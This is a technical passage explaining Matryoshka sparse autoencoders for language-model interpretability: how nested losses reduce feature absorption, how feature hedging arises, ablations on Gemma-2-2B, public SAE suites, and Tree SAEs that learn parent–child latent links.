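$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

If $\mathcal{M}$ contains only the full width, this is the loss of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used five sizes, and one training step looks roughly like this:

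```
a     = batch_top_k(relu(W_enc @ (x - b_dec) + b_enc))
x_hat = b_dec
loss  = 0
start = 0
for end in [2048, 6144, 14336, 30720, 65536]:
    x_hat = x_hat + W_dec[:, start:end] @ a[start:end]
    loss  = loss + squared_error(x, x_hat)
    start = end
loss  = loss + alpha * aux_loss
```

BatchTopK chooses the active latents once, from the whole dictionary, before the loop begins, so no prefix has its own sparsity budget. The loop then adds one group of latents at a time and records the error after each. A latent in the first group therefore affects all five errors, while a latent in the last group affects only one.

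Each latent's contribution enters the running sum only once, so the five reconstructions take much less computation than five separate SAEs. Training still took about 50% longer than for a standard SAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which builds on the method, lists this extra computation as one of the method's drawbacks.

### Why the gap no longer pays

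In the earlier example, the parent feature is present on 25% of tokens, and its child is present on 5%, only alongside the parent. Both have strength 1, and their directions are perpendicular. A nested dictionary for these features could have two sizes. The inner prefix holds only the parent's latent, which points along the parent feature, and the full dictionary holds both latents.

On the 5% of tokens where both features are present, the inner prefix cannot represent the child. The squared error on such a token is 1 if the parent's latent fires and 2 if it doesn't, because the prefix then reconstructs neither feature.

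| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| Error of the inner prefix | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Average active latents | 0.30 | 0.25 |

With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, the total loss is $0.05 + 0.30\lambda$ for the faithful dictionary and $0.10 + 0.25\lambda$ for the absorbed one, so the faithful dictionary has the lower loss whenever $\lambda$ is below 1. This is also the range in which the child's latent in the faithful dictionary removes more error than it adds in penalty. Without the inner prefix, the absorbed dictionary has the lower loss at every positive $\lambda$.

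Under BatchTopK, a gap frees one activation on each child token. In an ordinary SAE, the gap is worthwhile if the freed activation reduces the error at all. In the nested one, the freed activation has to reduce the summed error by more than 1 to offset the error the gap adds in the inner prefix. If there are five nested sizes, with the parent in the first group and the child in the last, four reconstructions lack the child's latent, so the gap adds 4 to the summed error. Absorption can still happen, but only where using the freed activation elsewhere reduces the error by more than the gap adds.

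The protection also requires the parent and child latents to be in different groups. If they are in the same group, every prefix contains both or neither. The faithful and absorbed dictionaries then have equal errors for every prefix, and training still favors absorption. This can happen with a first group of 2,048 latents, which is large enough to hold both "animal" and "dog".

Broad features end up in the first group because that group has to reduce the error as much as it can on its own, not because anyone assigns latents to groups by breadth. In the example, the average error with an empty prefix is 0.30. The parent's latent reduces this error by 0.25, while a latent for parent and child combined, which fires only on child tokens, reduces it by 0.10. The parent's latent is more useful in an early group because it helps on more tokens.

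A feature's strength also affects which latent comes first. If the child had strength $s$ instead of 1, the combined latent would reduce the error by $0.05\,(1 + s^2)$, which is more than 0.25 once the child is over twice as strong as the parent. A rare but strong feature could then take the early place. Nesting therefore sorts latents by how much error they remove, and broader latents often, but not always, remove more.

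The calculation also assumes that the parent's latent points exactly along the parent feature. If the latent could turn, it would lean towards the child feature, which is a form of hedging.

### A synthetic tree and the return of "Lily"

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on data with known parent and child features. They arranged 20 features in a tree, gave each its own direction in 20 dimensions, and let a child appear only when its parent did. They then trained a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents.

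In the standard SAE, parent latents did not fire whenever one of their children was active, and parents and children had very similar decoder directions. In the Matryoshka SAE, parent latents still fired when their children were active, and each latent matched one feature, apart from small traces of others.

This version used 10 prefixes per batch, with lengths drawn from a distribution that favours short ones, and always included the full dictionary. It also adjusted the sparsity penalty during training to reach the true average of 1.23 active features, an adjustment the paper lists only for the Matryoshka SAE. Absorption lowers the number of active latents, so aiming for the true number probably weakens the incentive to absorb. Nesting may therefore not explain all of the difference between the two SAEs. The experiment also gave both SAEs exactly as many latents as there were features,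 which nobody can do for a language model.

The children's-stories experiment has no list of true features, so the researchers used small SAEs as a reference. They trained SAEs with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents at each of three kinds of location in a four-layer model, then traced how each latent's concept changed as the dictionary grew.

To link a latent $A$ in one SAE to a latent $B$ in a wider one, the researchers compared the two latents' activations on only the tokens where $B$ fires. A broad latent fires on nearly all the tokens of a narrower one, so this one-sided comparison picks out likely parents. They multiplied the result by the ratio of $B$'s highest activation to $A$'s, to give less weight to latents that fire only weakly, and kept pairs that scored above 0.6. Many latents had more than one parent by this measure, but the published trees show only the best-scoring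 parent and so omit the other links.

The researchers found the gaps at "Lily" and "Sue" in the 1,000-latent SAE this way. They then trained a Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity. Although it is about 25 times as wide as the SAE where the gaps first appeared, it has a latent for "Lily", a latent for "Sue" and a latent for female names that fires on both. This is one example that the researchers picked out, so it is weak evidence of how often nesting succeeds.

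### Results on Gemma-2-2B

The larger test used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Bussmann and colleagues trained five Matryoshka SAEs on 500 million tokens each. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, and their L0s were 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. They compared these SAEs with six other designs from the SAEBench suite, including TopK, BatchTopK, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, using the same data order and training settings.

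| At an L0 of 40 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The nested SAE had about a tenth as much feature absorption as the non-nested SAE, and it represented each first letter with a single latent. Both absorption scores come from the spelling test, so the drop could be smaller for concepts with fewer or less distinct subconcepts.

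Some loss of reconstruction is to be expected, because avoiding absorption uses more of the 40 activations and leaves fewer for everything else. When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into Gemma, it predicted the next token about as well with the Matryoshka SAE as with competing SAEs, especially at larger L0s. They suggest that the Matryoshka SAE's latents capture more of what the model uses. The result fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the missing 2% of variance matters little for prediction.

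Bussmann and colleagues repeated the comparison at about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents to see whether the benefit holds as dictionaries grow. On almost every measure, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or stayed level as they grew, while the other designs often got worse. The Matryoshka SAEs also scored higher on tests of removing a single concept, and their decoder directions overlapped less, which suggests fewer merged concepts.

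Nesting did not make latents much easier to describe. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of 1,000 latents and then predicted from each description where the latent would fire. Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs scored about the same. This test probably detects absorption poorly, because a latent for words starting with S that doesn't fire on "short" will still match its description on nearly every sample.

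Nesting also made no clear difference in models trained only on board games, where researchers know many of the features in advance, such as which piece stands on which square. In a chess model, the Matryoshka SAE recovered the board about as well as other designs at L0s up to 150 and somewhat worse above that. Bussmann and colleagues point out that this model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is already large relative to that number. That may explain the decline at high L0, but it doesn't explain why nesting didn't help at low L0. Facts about single squares may have few parent and child features, so there would be little for nesting to protect.

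### Where the active latents sit

A separate Matryoshka SAE, with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, shows how unevenly the groups share the work. Bussmann and colleagues report the average number of active latents in each prefix, from which one can work out the figures for each group:

| Latents | Active per token | Average share of tokens on which a latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2,304 | 22 | 0.95% |
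| 2,305–4,608 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 4,609–9,216 | 2 | 0.04% |
| 9,217–18,432 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 18,433–36,864 | 3 | 0.02% |

The first sixteenth of the dictionary supplies more than two thirds of the active latents, and its latents fire about 60 times as often as those in the last group. Broad concepts are common, so a dictionary sorted by breadth would show this pattern. The pattern doesn't prove that the dictionary is sorted this way, because a latent can fire often without being the parent of any other latent, and the loss rewards early latents for firing often whatever they represent.

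After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so whether an early latent fires no longer depends on the later ones. A researcher can then cut the dictionary off at any of the nested sizes and use the first part as a smaller SAE. These smaller SAEs explained less variance than separate BatchTopK SAEs with the same width and L0. They also did worse on next-token prediction, but the gap shrank as their size increased.

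### What the ablations say about the trade-off

Every design choice in the loss changes how strongly the loss protects early latents. Bussmann and colleagues varied four of these choices on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, training on 200 million tokens each time. The random-prefix test used about 16,000 latents, and the others used about 65,000. In the table, "prediction" means how well Gemma predicts the next token from the reconstruction. "Cue removal" means how well switching off a few latents removes a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions.

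| Change to the standard design | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each error by the number of latents it adds | prediction | absorption, cue removal |
| Stop gradients between groups | absorption at low L0 | prediction, probing, cue removal |
| Three groups instead of five | prediction | absorption, cue removal |
| Ten groups instead of five | absorption, slightly | prediction, automated descriptions |
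| Random prefixes instead of fixed ones | no clear gain | probing and cue removal, slightly |

The weighting result follows from the two-feature example. If the inner error counts only $w$ times as much, the gap adds $0.05w$ to the loss instead of 0.05, and the faithful dictionary has the lower loss only when $\lambda$ is below $w$. For prefixes of 25%, 50% and 100% of the dictionary, the weighted version uses weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 instead of three equal ones. This modest shift brought prediction close to BatchTopK's level but lost some of the protection. The researchers kept equal weights, partly because the difference in prediction had disappeared in their main experiment, which used more training and a larger L0.

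The number of groups has a similar effect. With 65,536 latents, the first group has 8,192 in the three-group version, 2,048 in the standard version and 384 in the ten-group version. With a smaller first group and more boundaries, fewer parents are in the same group as their children, but more of the SAE's capacity also goes to reconstructions that nobody will use. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the exact number isn't critical and that five is a reasonable compromise.

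Stopping gradients has mixed results. In the standard design, the errors of the larger prefixes also adjust the early latents, and in the two-feature example the full dictionary's share of the loss still pushes the parent's latent towards not firing. Stopping these gradients should help, and at low L0 it did reduce absorption, but most other scores fell. *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, a forum post announcing a set of public SAEs, offers an explanation from toy models. Hedging and absorption pull an early latent's encoder in opposite directions, so a little pressure towards absorption offsets some of the hedging. For that reason, the post's SAEs were trained without stopping the gradients.

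In theory, random prefix sizes have an advantage over fixed ones, because a cut-off that changes from batch to batch will eventually fall between any parent latent and its child, whereas fixed sizes never separate two latents in the same group. In practice, random sizes scored about the same or slightly lower, and they may complicate training across several processors. First-letter tests may be too coarse to show the benefit, because many of the child words are rare enough to end up in a later group than the parent even with fixed sizes.

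Most of these results lie on a scale from an ordinary BatchTopK SAE to a heavily nested one. More nesting protects broad latents but worsens reconstruction. No setting in the ablations improves both, so the choice depends on what a researcher wants the dictionary for.

### Which public suites use nesting

Most researchers don't train their own SAEs, so the design of the large public collections determines which features they see. The first Gemma Scope used flat dictionaries, and Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every Gemma Scope SAE they tested. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, used a modified TopK and came out two months before the Matryoshka design.

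Google DeepMind used nested, or Matryoshka, training for Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025. The suite covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of up to about a million latents on selected layers. McDougall and colleagues wrote in their announcement that Matryoshka training helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and fixes certain flaws found in the first Gemma Scope. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a forum post from the same team, names absorption as the flaw and refers to earlier evidence that nesting reduces it.

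The suite protects broad features with "a version of Matryoshka loss", but it uses JumpReLU instead of BatchTopK, so the results on Gemma-2-2B may not carry over. It also penalizes latents that fire very often, which limits the broadest features. According to McDougall and colleagues, an aggressive form of this penalty can eliminate all latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. A concept as common as "noun" then can't have a single latent that fires on every noun.

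McDougall and colleagues also used the ordering to initialize the Gemma Scope 2 models that read several layers at once, which take a lot of compute to train from scratch. They started these models from prefixes of the single-layer SAEs, since the early latents should be the most important. At first this picked nearly the same concept from layer after layer, so they began skipping any latent that closely matched one already taken from an earlier layer.

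The SAEs in *a bunch of matryoshka saes* take the opposite approach to common latents. They cover the layers of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-1B. Each has 32,768 latents, with nested sizes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. The two smallest sizes are narrower than the model's activation vectors, which makes it easier to study the most frequent features. One latent in the first group of an SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B fires very noisily on prepositions and on conjunctions such as "because". In a standard SAE, a latent for a part of speech would overlap with so many narrower concepts that absorption would probably leave little of it.

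Newer models also have nested SAEs. Chanin published one with about 131,000 latents for Gemma-4-31B in *Gemma 4 SAEs*. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* page lists another with about 65,000 latents for a smaller model and dates the collection to June 2026.

Not every recent SAE collection uses nesting. *Qwen-Scope* (May 2026), the Qwen team's collection for seven of its own models, uses plain TopK with the AuxK loss, and its training section describes no nested loss. For two models it includes dictionaries of about 128,000 latents to capture finer structure. Absorption in flat dictionaries tends to rise with width, so anyone looking for a broad concept in these SAEs should probably check several latents before concluding that one covers it.

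McDougall and colleagues, the team behind Gemma Scope 2, list as an open problem whether Matryoshka SAEs help resolve feature splitting. A later experiment with SAEs for Gemma 3 gives some reason for caution. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tested whether the latents active on a noun such as "shovel" stay active when the noun follows a compatible adjective such as "yellow", using 200 nouns with five adjectives each. It found that adding an adjective changes the set of active latents substantially more than it changes the concept for a person. The paper did not compare nested with flat dictionaries, so this mismatch might have been larger without nesting.

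## What does a nested dictionary get wrong?

A Matryoshka SAE protects broad latents by training its first group of latents to reconstruct every activation on its own. That group is in effect a narrow SAE, with no latents for most of the features in the text. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how training a narrow SAE mixes part of a feature that has no latent into the latent of a feature it tends to occur with. Because of this effect, called feature hedging, an early latent for "punctuation mark" might point partly towards "comma".

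### One latent for two features

Suppose an SAE has a single latent, and the data contain two perpendicular features of strength 1, a parent and its child. The parent appears alone on 30% of tokens and with the child on 10%, and the other 60% contain neither. The latent's encoder and decoder use the same direction, which is rotated by an angle $\theta$ from the parent towards the child.

The squared error is then $\sin^2\theta$ on tokens with only the parent and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ on tokens with both features, so the average is

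$$E(\theta) = 0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A latent exactly along the parent has an error of 0.10, all of it from missing the child. The error is lowest where $\tan 2\theta = 2 \times 0.1 / 0.3$, which gives an angle of about 17 degrees from the parent and an error of about 0.07. Training therefore pushes the latent toward a direction that matches neither feature exactly.

In general, the best angle satisfies $\tan 2\theta = 2p_{\text{both}}/p_{\text{alone}}$, so the latent points exactly along the parent only if the child never appears. If the parent appears alone on 10% of tokens and with the child on 30%, the angle is about 40 degrees, close to the 45 degrees that would weight both features equally.

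A sparsity penalty hardly changes this, because the latent fires on the same 40% of tokens whether or not its direction includes the child. Chanin and colleagues added an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 and found the minimum in the same place. A low L0 creates the same incentive to mix features, but in that case the second feature can have its own latent, which is not among the few allowed to fire.

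They also trained single-latent SAEs on two features in 50 dimensions. The main feature was present on 25% of inputs, and the researchers varied how often the second feature accompanied it:

| Relation | Second feature when main is present | Second feature when main is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | the main feature only |
| Child of the main feature | 20% | 0% | main feature plus some of the second |
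| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | the same mixture, unless the L1 penalty was high |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | main feature minus some of the second |

In the parent–child case, the second feature's share was about a quarter of the main feature's. The formula for $\theta$ predicts 0.24.

A high sparsity penalty helped when features were positively correlated, because the mixed latent also fires on inputs that contain only the second feature, which makes the code less sparse. Subtracting a feature causes no extra firing, so the penalty did not reduce negative mixtures.

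When the features were independent, the latent was correct, but the decoder offset, which the SAE adds to every reconstruction, still contained the second feature at a strength of 0.2, equal to that feature's frequency. The offset acts like a latent that is always on, so every feature is in effect a child of the offset.

With a second latent, the SAE recovered both the positively and the negatively correlated pairs exactly, even with a low penalty, so the earlier failure was due to a lack of width. A second latent doesn't solve the problem for the parent–child pair, because the SAE can then absorb the parent into the child's latent.

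### How hedging differs from absorption

Both problems distort the latent for a broad feature, but they have nearly opposite causes and remedies:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | pressure for sparsity | squared reconstruction error |
| Relation between the features | parent and child | any correlation |
| Features with their own latent | both | only one |
| Effect on encoder and decoder | different | nearly the same |
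| Effect of a wider dictionary | worse | better |

Under absorption, the parent latent's decoder direction stays correct, but its encoder subtracts the child, so the latent doesn't fire on the child's tokens. Under hedging, the parent latent still fires on those tokens, but its encoder and decoder both contain some of the child. A researcher reading the parent latent's top examples might miss either problem.

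Zhang and colleagues define hedging differently, as a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. They rule it out as an explanation for their Pythia-160M results because the two directions were closely aligned, with a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But hedging as Chanin and colleagues define it changes both directions in the same way, so close alignment doesn't rule it out.

Changing a dictionary's width therefore reduces one problem but worsens the other. A Matryoshka SAE has both a narrow part and a wide part, and adding latents at the end can't improve the inner reconstructions because they don't include those latents.

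An earlier forum post on the same research, also titled *Feature Hedging* (2025), shows this with 20 perpendicular features. Three are parents with three mutually exclusive children each, and the other eight are independent. A Matryoshka SAE with nested sizes of 3, 12 and 20 put the parents in its first group, as intended, but each parent's latent also contained some of its children.

This problem should be worse when the first group is smaller. The post *a bunch of matryoshka saes*, whose SAEs have only 128 latents in the first group, warns that hedging may distort the concepts found there, which are very common. That might be one reason its latent for prepositions and conjunctions is so noisy, though the post doesn't test this.

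### Measuring hedging in Gemma

In a language model, researchers can check only indirectly whether a latent contains traces of a missing feature, by adding latents to a trained SAE and seeing how the old ones change. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now gets its own latent, that part should disappear from the old latent's direction.

The forum post *Feature Hedging* reports a first test on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers started with 64 latents and added 64 at a time until there were 512. About 40–50% of the change in the old decoder directions lay in the space spanned by the new latents, compared with about 2% for 64 random directions.

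Chanin and colleagues turned this test into a score called hedging degree. They train an SAE, make two copies and add 64 latents to one. They then train both copies on the same additional text, so any systematic difference between the copies comes from the added latents. For each original latent, they compare its decoder direction in the two copies and measure how much of the difference lies in the space spanned by the new latents. They subtract the amount that 64 random directions would capture and average the result over the original latents. A score above zero means more hedging than chance would produce.

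The score uses decoder directions so that absorption doesn't affect it. If a new latent represents a child of an old latent's feature, absorption changes the old latent's encoder but not its decoder.

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the researchers measured hedging degree in SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 latents. It was far higher in those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell steeply as the dictionaries grew, but no SAE reached zero.

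Some of this fall may come from how the score is calculated. Adding 64 latents enlarges a dictionary of 128 by half, but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. In the larger dictionary, the few features that the new latents represent are probably related to only a small share of the old latents, but the score averages over all of them. The score also depends on how many latents the researchers add, and in one SAE it kept rising until they added about 250. It is therefore better for comparing similar SAEs than for estimating how much hedging remains in a wide one.

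Other settings mattered less than width. A very low L0 increased hedging somewhat in BatchTopK SAEs, and the choice of layer had no large effect. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs, perhaps because an L1 penalty discourages mixtures of positively correlated features.

In one case, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an L1 SAE with 8,192 latents and continued training. The new latent fires on code that links a web page to CSS, the files that control the page's appearance. Latent 3094 lost more of the new latent's direction than any other old latent did. It fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that specifies what kind of file a link points to, usually a CSS file but sometimes something else, such as an icon. This latent for the broader concept had apparently contained part of the direction for its most common special case.

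The researchers picked this latent because it changed the most, so it is not typical. They also judged the relation between the two concepts from the text that activates the latents, without checking that one is strictly the parent of the other.

### Changing how training counts errors

Squaring the error penalizes one large mistake more than several small ones. In the example with one latent, turning the latent by 17 degrees adds a small error on the 30% of tokens with only the parent and removes part of a large error on the 10% with both. Without squaring, the correct latent has the lower average error, at 0.10 compared with about 0.15 for the turned one.

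The unsquared error can have several local minima, so training on it from the start could settle on the wrong one. The researchers therefore start with the squared error and switch to the unsquared error partway through training, a method they call snap loss. In the forum post *Feature Hedging*, snap loss fully corrected the single-latent SAEs and removed most of the mixing from the Matryoshka SAE with 20 features.

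Snap loss failed in harder cases. In another toy model, five latents had to represent 20 features, 15 of which were correlated with the rest. Snap loss gave much cleaner latents when each of the 15 was present on 10% of inputs, but it no longer prevented hedging at 15%. It also failed when a parent feature had 14 children and never appeared without at least one of them. Many broad concepts likewise never appear without a more specific one. For example, every punctuation mark is a particular kind of mark.

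The post compared SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with the different losses, using five random seeds each, and found no clear difference on any benchmark. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* includes both versions for each layer of that model, and on layer 12 both explain 72.6% of the variance. Either hedging in language models is too strong for the method to overcome, or its effects are too small to show up in these scores.

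### Balancing one fault against the other

Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder direction, and absorption subtracts it. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to make the two effects cancel out. Their balanced Matryoshka SAE multiplies the error of each nested reconstruction by a weight $\beta_m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

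This is the BatchTopK version. An L1 version also multiplies each level's sparsity penalty by $\beta_m$. Setting every weight to 1 gives the standard Matryoshka loss. If only the full dictionary has a weight above zero, the loss is that of an ordinary SAE.

The test used a parent feature present on 25% of inputs, with three child features that each appear on 15% of the parent's inputs. The inner level held only the parent's latent, and the full dictionary held four latents. With no weight on the inner level, the parent's latent developed the usual absorption gaps. When only the inner level trained that latent, it had no gaps but took on part of each child feature. At $\beta = 0.25$, these two effects almost cancelled and the SAE was close to perfect. Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows that the right weight can preserve a good dictionary, but not that training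 would find one from a random start.

Cancellation is harder when the children differ in frequency. When the researchers changed the three rates to 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best single weight became about 0.17, which left a little hedging towards the most common child and a little absorption of the rarest. The single-latent formula helps explain why. On its own, a child present on half of the parent's inputs would turn the latent by about 32 degrees, while one present on 2% would turn it by about 1 degree. A weight high enough to prevent absorption of the rare child therefore produces too much hedging towards the common one.

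In a language model, one weight has to apply to every latent in a level and all their children. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent but leave this to future work.

They tried the simpler version on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 40 and nested sizes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768. The full dictionary had a weight of 1, and each smaller level's weight was that of the next larger level times a fixed multiplier. A multiplier of 0.75, for example, gives weights of about 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. For each multiplier, they trained ten SAEs with different random seeds.

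A multiplier of about 0.75 gave better results than either a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE on three measures:

- how well single latents predict known concepts
- how few latents share a single first letter
- how selectively switching off latents disrupts one concept and spares the others.

Absorption stayed low, but higher multipliers did better on the cue-removal test. The researchers couldn't explain this, because that test and the selective-disruption test should measure much the same thing.

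Bussmann and colleagues had also found that less weight on the inner levels made cue removal worse, and in their experiment it increased absorption as well. The two studies used different nested sizes and amounts of training, so they don't directly conflict. Together, they suggest that slightly less weight on the inner levels helps with some uses and harms others.

Researchers can also adjust the balance by choosing which errors train the early latents. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a forum post by one of the creators of SynthSAEBench, describes experiments that the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 ran on that benchmark with light guidance. One change that helped trained the early groups of latents on their own error and the full dictionary's error, but not on the errors of the levels in between. This keeps some of the pressure towards absorption that full separation removes.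 The researcher has not yet confirmed the improvement on language models.

### Right timing, wrong direction

SynthSAEBench can show how much a narrow width harms an SAE, because its SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as the data have features. The benchmark scores an SAE by matching its latents with true features and averaging the cosine similarity between their directions, so a perfect score is 1. The best SAE in the original study, a Matryoshka SAE, scored 0.78.

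In the later experiments, Claude's combined changes raised this score to 0.84. They also raised F1, the score for detecting features, from 0.88 to 0.97, matching classifiers trained on labelled data. The researcher had expected hedging to prevent such accurate detection.

The researcher tested how closely learned directions could match the true ones by training only a decoder, with 4,096 latents, on the features' true activations. Even without encoder errors, the similarity reached only about 0.87, probably because the decoder was trained on squared error with too few latents. On this benchmark, hedging therefore does less harm to latents used as detectors than to those used for steering. The result comes from one synthetic dataset, and the researcher suspects that some of the gains are specific to it.

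### Dead latents in the early groups

Nested SAEs can also end up with more dead latents. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, most SAE designs had few or none, but at an L0 of 15 the number rose in ordinary BatchTopK SAEs and rose much more in Matryoshka SAEs, despite the AuxK loss. These latents still fired occasionally, but so rarely that training counted them as dead. The researchers think these SAEs had settled into poor local minima, and they attribute the Matryoshka SAEs' weaker scores at low L0 to the dead latents rather than to nesting itself.

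Part of the trouble is that AuxK trains every dead latent on the error left by the full dictionary. A dead latent among the first 128 should instead help with the much larger error left by those 128 latents alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore compute a separate auxiliary loss for each nested size $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux},m} = s_m\,\|\mathbf{e}_m - \hat{\mathbf{e}}_m\|_2^2, \qquad \mathbf{e}_m = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$$

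Here $\mathbf{e}_m$ is the error of the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\hat{\mathbf{e}}_m$ is a reconstruction of that error from only the dead latents in the group that ends at $m$. The factor $s_m$ reduces the loss when few latents in the group are dead. This version left fewer dead latents and produced better SAEs, especially at low L0, but it did not eliminate the problem.

*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes another remedy, which is to sort the latents by how often they fire before computing the nested errors. Dead latents then always belong to the last group, where the full dictionary's error is the right one to train on. A late latent that learns a common concept can also move to an earlier position without unlearning it. The researcher thinks this change is almost certainly an improvement but has not yet trained enough language-model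 SAEs to prove it.

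## Can a dictionary learn which features are special cases of others?

A Matryoshka SAE may place "animal" in its first group of latents and "dog" in its third, but nothing in the trained dictionary links the two. Researchers have to look for the link afterwards, usually by checking which latents fire together. Several newer designs build the links in, either by letting a latent fire only when its parent does or by training each parent to match its children. Matching Pursuit SAEs store no links, but their encoder should suit features that form a hierarchy.

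### Why firing together is not enough

The usual search for parent and child latents relies on activation coverage, the share of a child's firings on which the parent also fires, but this accepts unrelated pairs. For example, one latent with no discernible meaning counted as a parent of many narrower ones. Cao and colleagues, who developed the Tree SAE, found that this latent's decoder direction lies close to the direction in which the activations vary most.

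Another latent, which fires mainly on time words such as "today" and "morning", appeared to have three children. Two are sensible special cases, including one for "Monday", but the third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent is only weakly active on those political tokens, which is still enough for coverage.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition, which concerns directions instead of firing. They train a linear probe to tell the tokens on which the child fires from all others, and treat the probe's direction $\mathbf{d}_c^*$ as the true direction of the child's concept. The score of a pair is

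$$S(p,c) = \min\big(\mathbf{d}_c^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_c,\;\; \mathbf{d}_c^* \cdot \mathbf{d}_p\big)$$

where $\mathbf{d}_c$ and $\mathbf{d}_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and the parent. The score is high only if both latents help to rebuild the child's concept. The political latent scored far lower with the time latent than the two real children did.

The reconstruction condition is also not enough on its own. A latent for number prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", was closer to the probe for "Monday" than the time latent was. But number prefixes are not a broader concept that includes Monday, and coverage rules this latent out.

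The probe is the weak point of this method. If the model represents a dog by adding two perpendicular directions, "animal" and "dog", then the "dog" direction alone separates dogs from everything else, because the representations of other animals also contain the "animal" direction. An ideal probe would have no component along "animal", so the true parent would score zero. Real probes usually include some of the parent's direction, since most tokens that aren't about dogs aren't about animals either, but how much they include depends on how the researcher trains them.

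### Training a tree

A Tree SAE arranges its latents in layers, two or four in the experiments. Each latent either has one parent in an earlier layer or hangs directly from an imaginary root. If $\tilde a_c$ is the activation that the encoder computes for a child, its final activation is

$$a_c = \begin{cases} \tilde a_c & \text{if the parent is active or the child hangs from the root} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

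so every link in the tree has perfect coverage by construction. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each layer. Each layer has its own TopK budget. At an L0 of 80, for example, the four layers fire 56, 11, 7 and 6 latents.

The summed loss is meant to satisfy the reconstruction condition. Cao and colleagues analyse one parent and one child on inputs where the child's concept is present at strength 1. If the child's latent points exactly along the concept and the parent's latent is unrelated to it, an ordinary SAE has a loss of 0, so training leaves the parent unchanged. The two-layer loss is 1 because the first layer misses the concept entirely, so training turns the parent towards the concept.

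This pull also causes hedging in Matryoshka SAEs. It moves the parent's latent towards the child's direction whether or not the model's own parent feature points that way, so a high reconstruction score may partly measure hedging. But pairs with higher coverage also met the condition more often in ordinary TopK SAEs, which have no such pull, so the condition does not result only from this loss.

During training, the algorithm changes the links based on error instead of meaning. At intervals of 3,000 steps or more, it adds up the loss on the tokens where each potential parent fires, then moves dead children to the parents with the most loss per child. If two parents have losses of 6 and 3 and there are three children to place, the first gets two and the second gets one. A relocated child learns whatever most reduces the error on its new parent's tokens. About halfway through training, the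 algorithm moves the latents that are still dead to the root, where they can fire on any token.

In a four-layer test, this reallocation reduced the share of dead latents in the third layer from 8% to almost zero. Cao and colleagues still list dead latents as a limitation of the design. In their main experiments, they applied the auxiliary loss only to the first layer, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead.

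### How the tree compares with other dictionaries

The main comparison used layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with about 24,600 latents per SAE and L0s from 32 to 80. All the SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens.

| Measure | Tree SAE against Matryoshka | Tree SAE against TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting and absorption of first letters | about equal | much better |
| Overlap between decoder directions | slightly worse | much better |
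| Variance explained and next-token prediction | better | better |
| Automated descriptions | about equal | about equal, better at an L0 of 80 |
| Parent–child pairs that meet both conditions | many more | many more |

The Tree SAE therefore seems to avoid the worse reconstruction that nesting usually causes. It also had less splitting and absorption than the Matryoshka SAE with about 6,000 latents, but the two were nearly equal with about 49,000.

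To count parent–child pairs, the researchers sampled 100 parents from the more active half of each dictionary. A pair passed if the decoder directions of both latents were among the five closest to the child's probe. The Tree SAE did best even when the researchers ignored its tree and searched for pairs by co-firing, as they had to do for the other designs, so its latents are better organised. Using the tree's stored links raised its count slightly. But the test checks for the property that the Tree SAE's training loss was designed to produce, and some of the tree's own links fail it.

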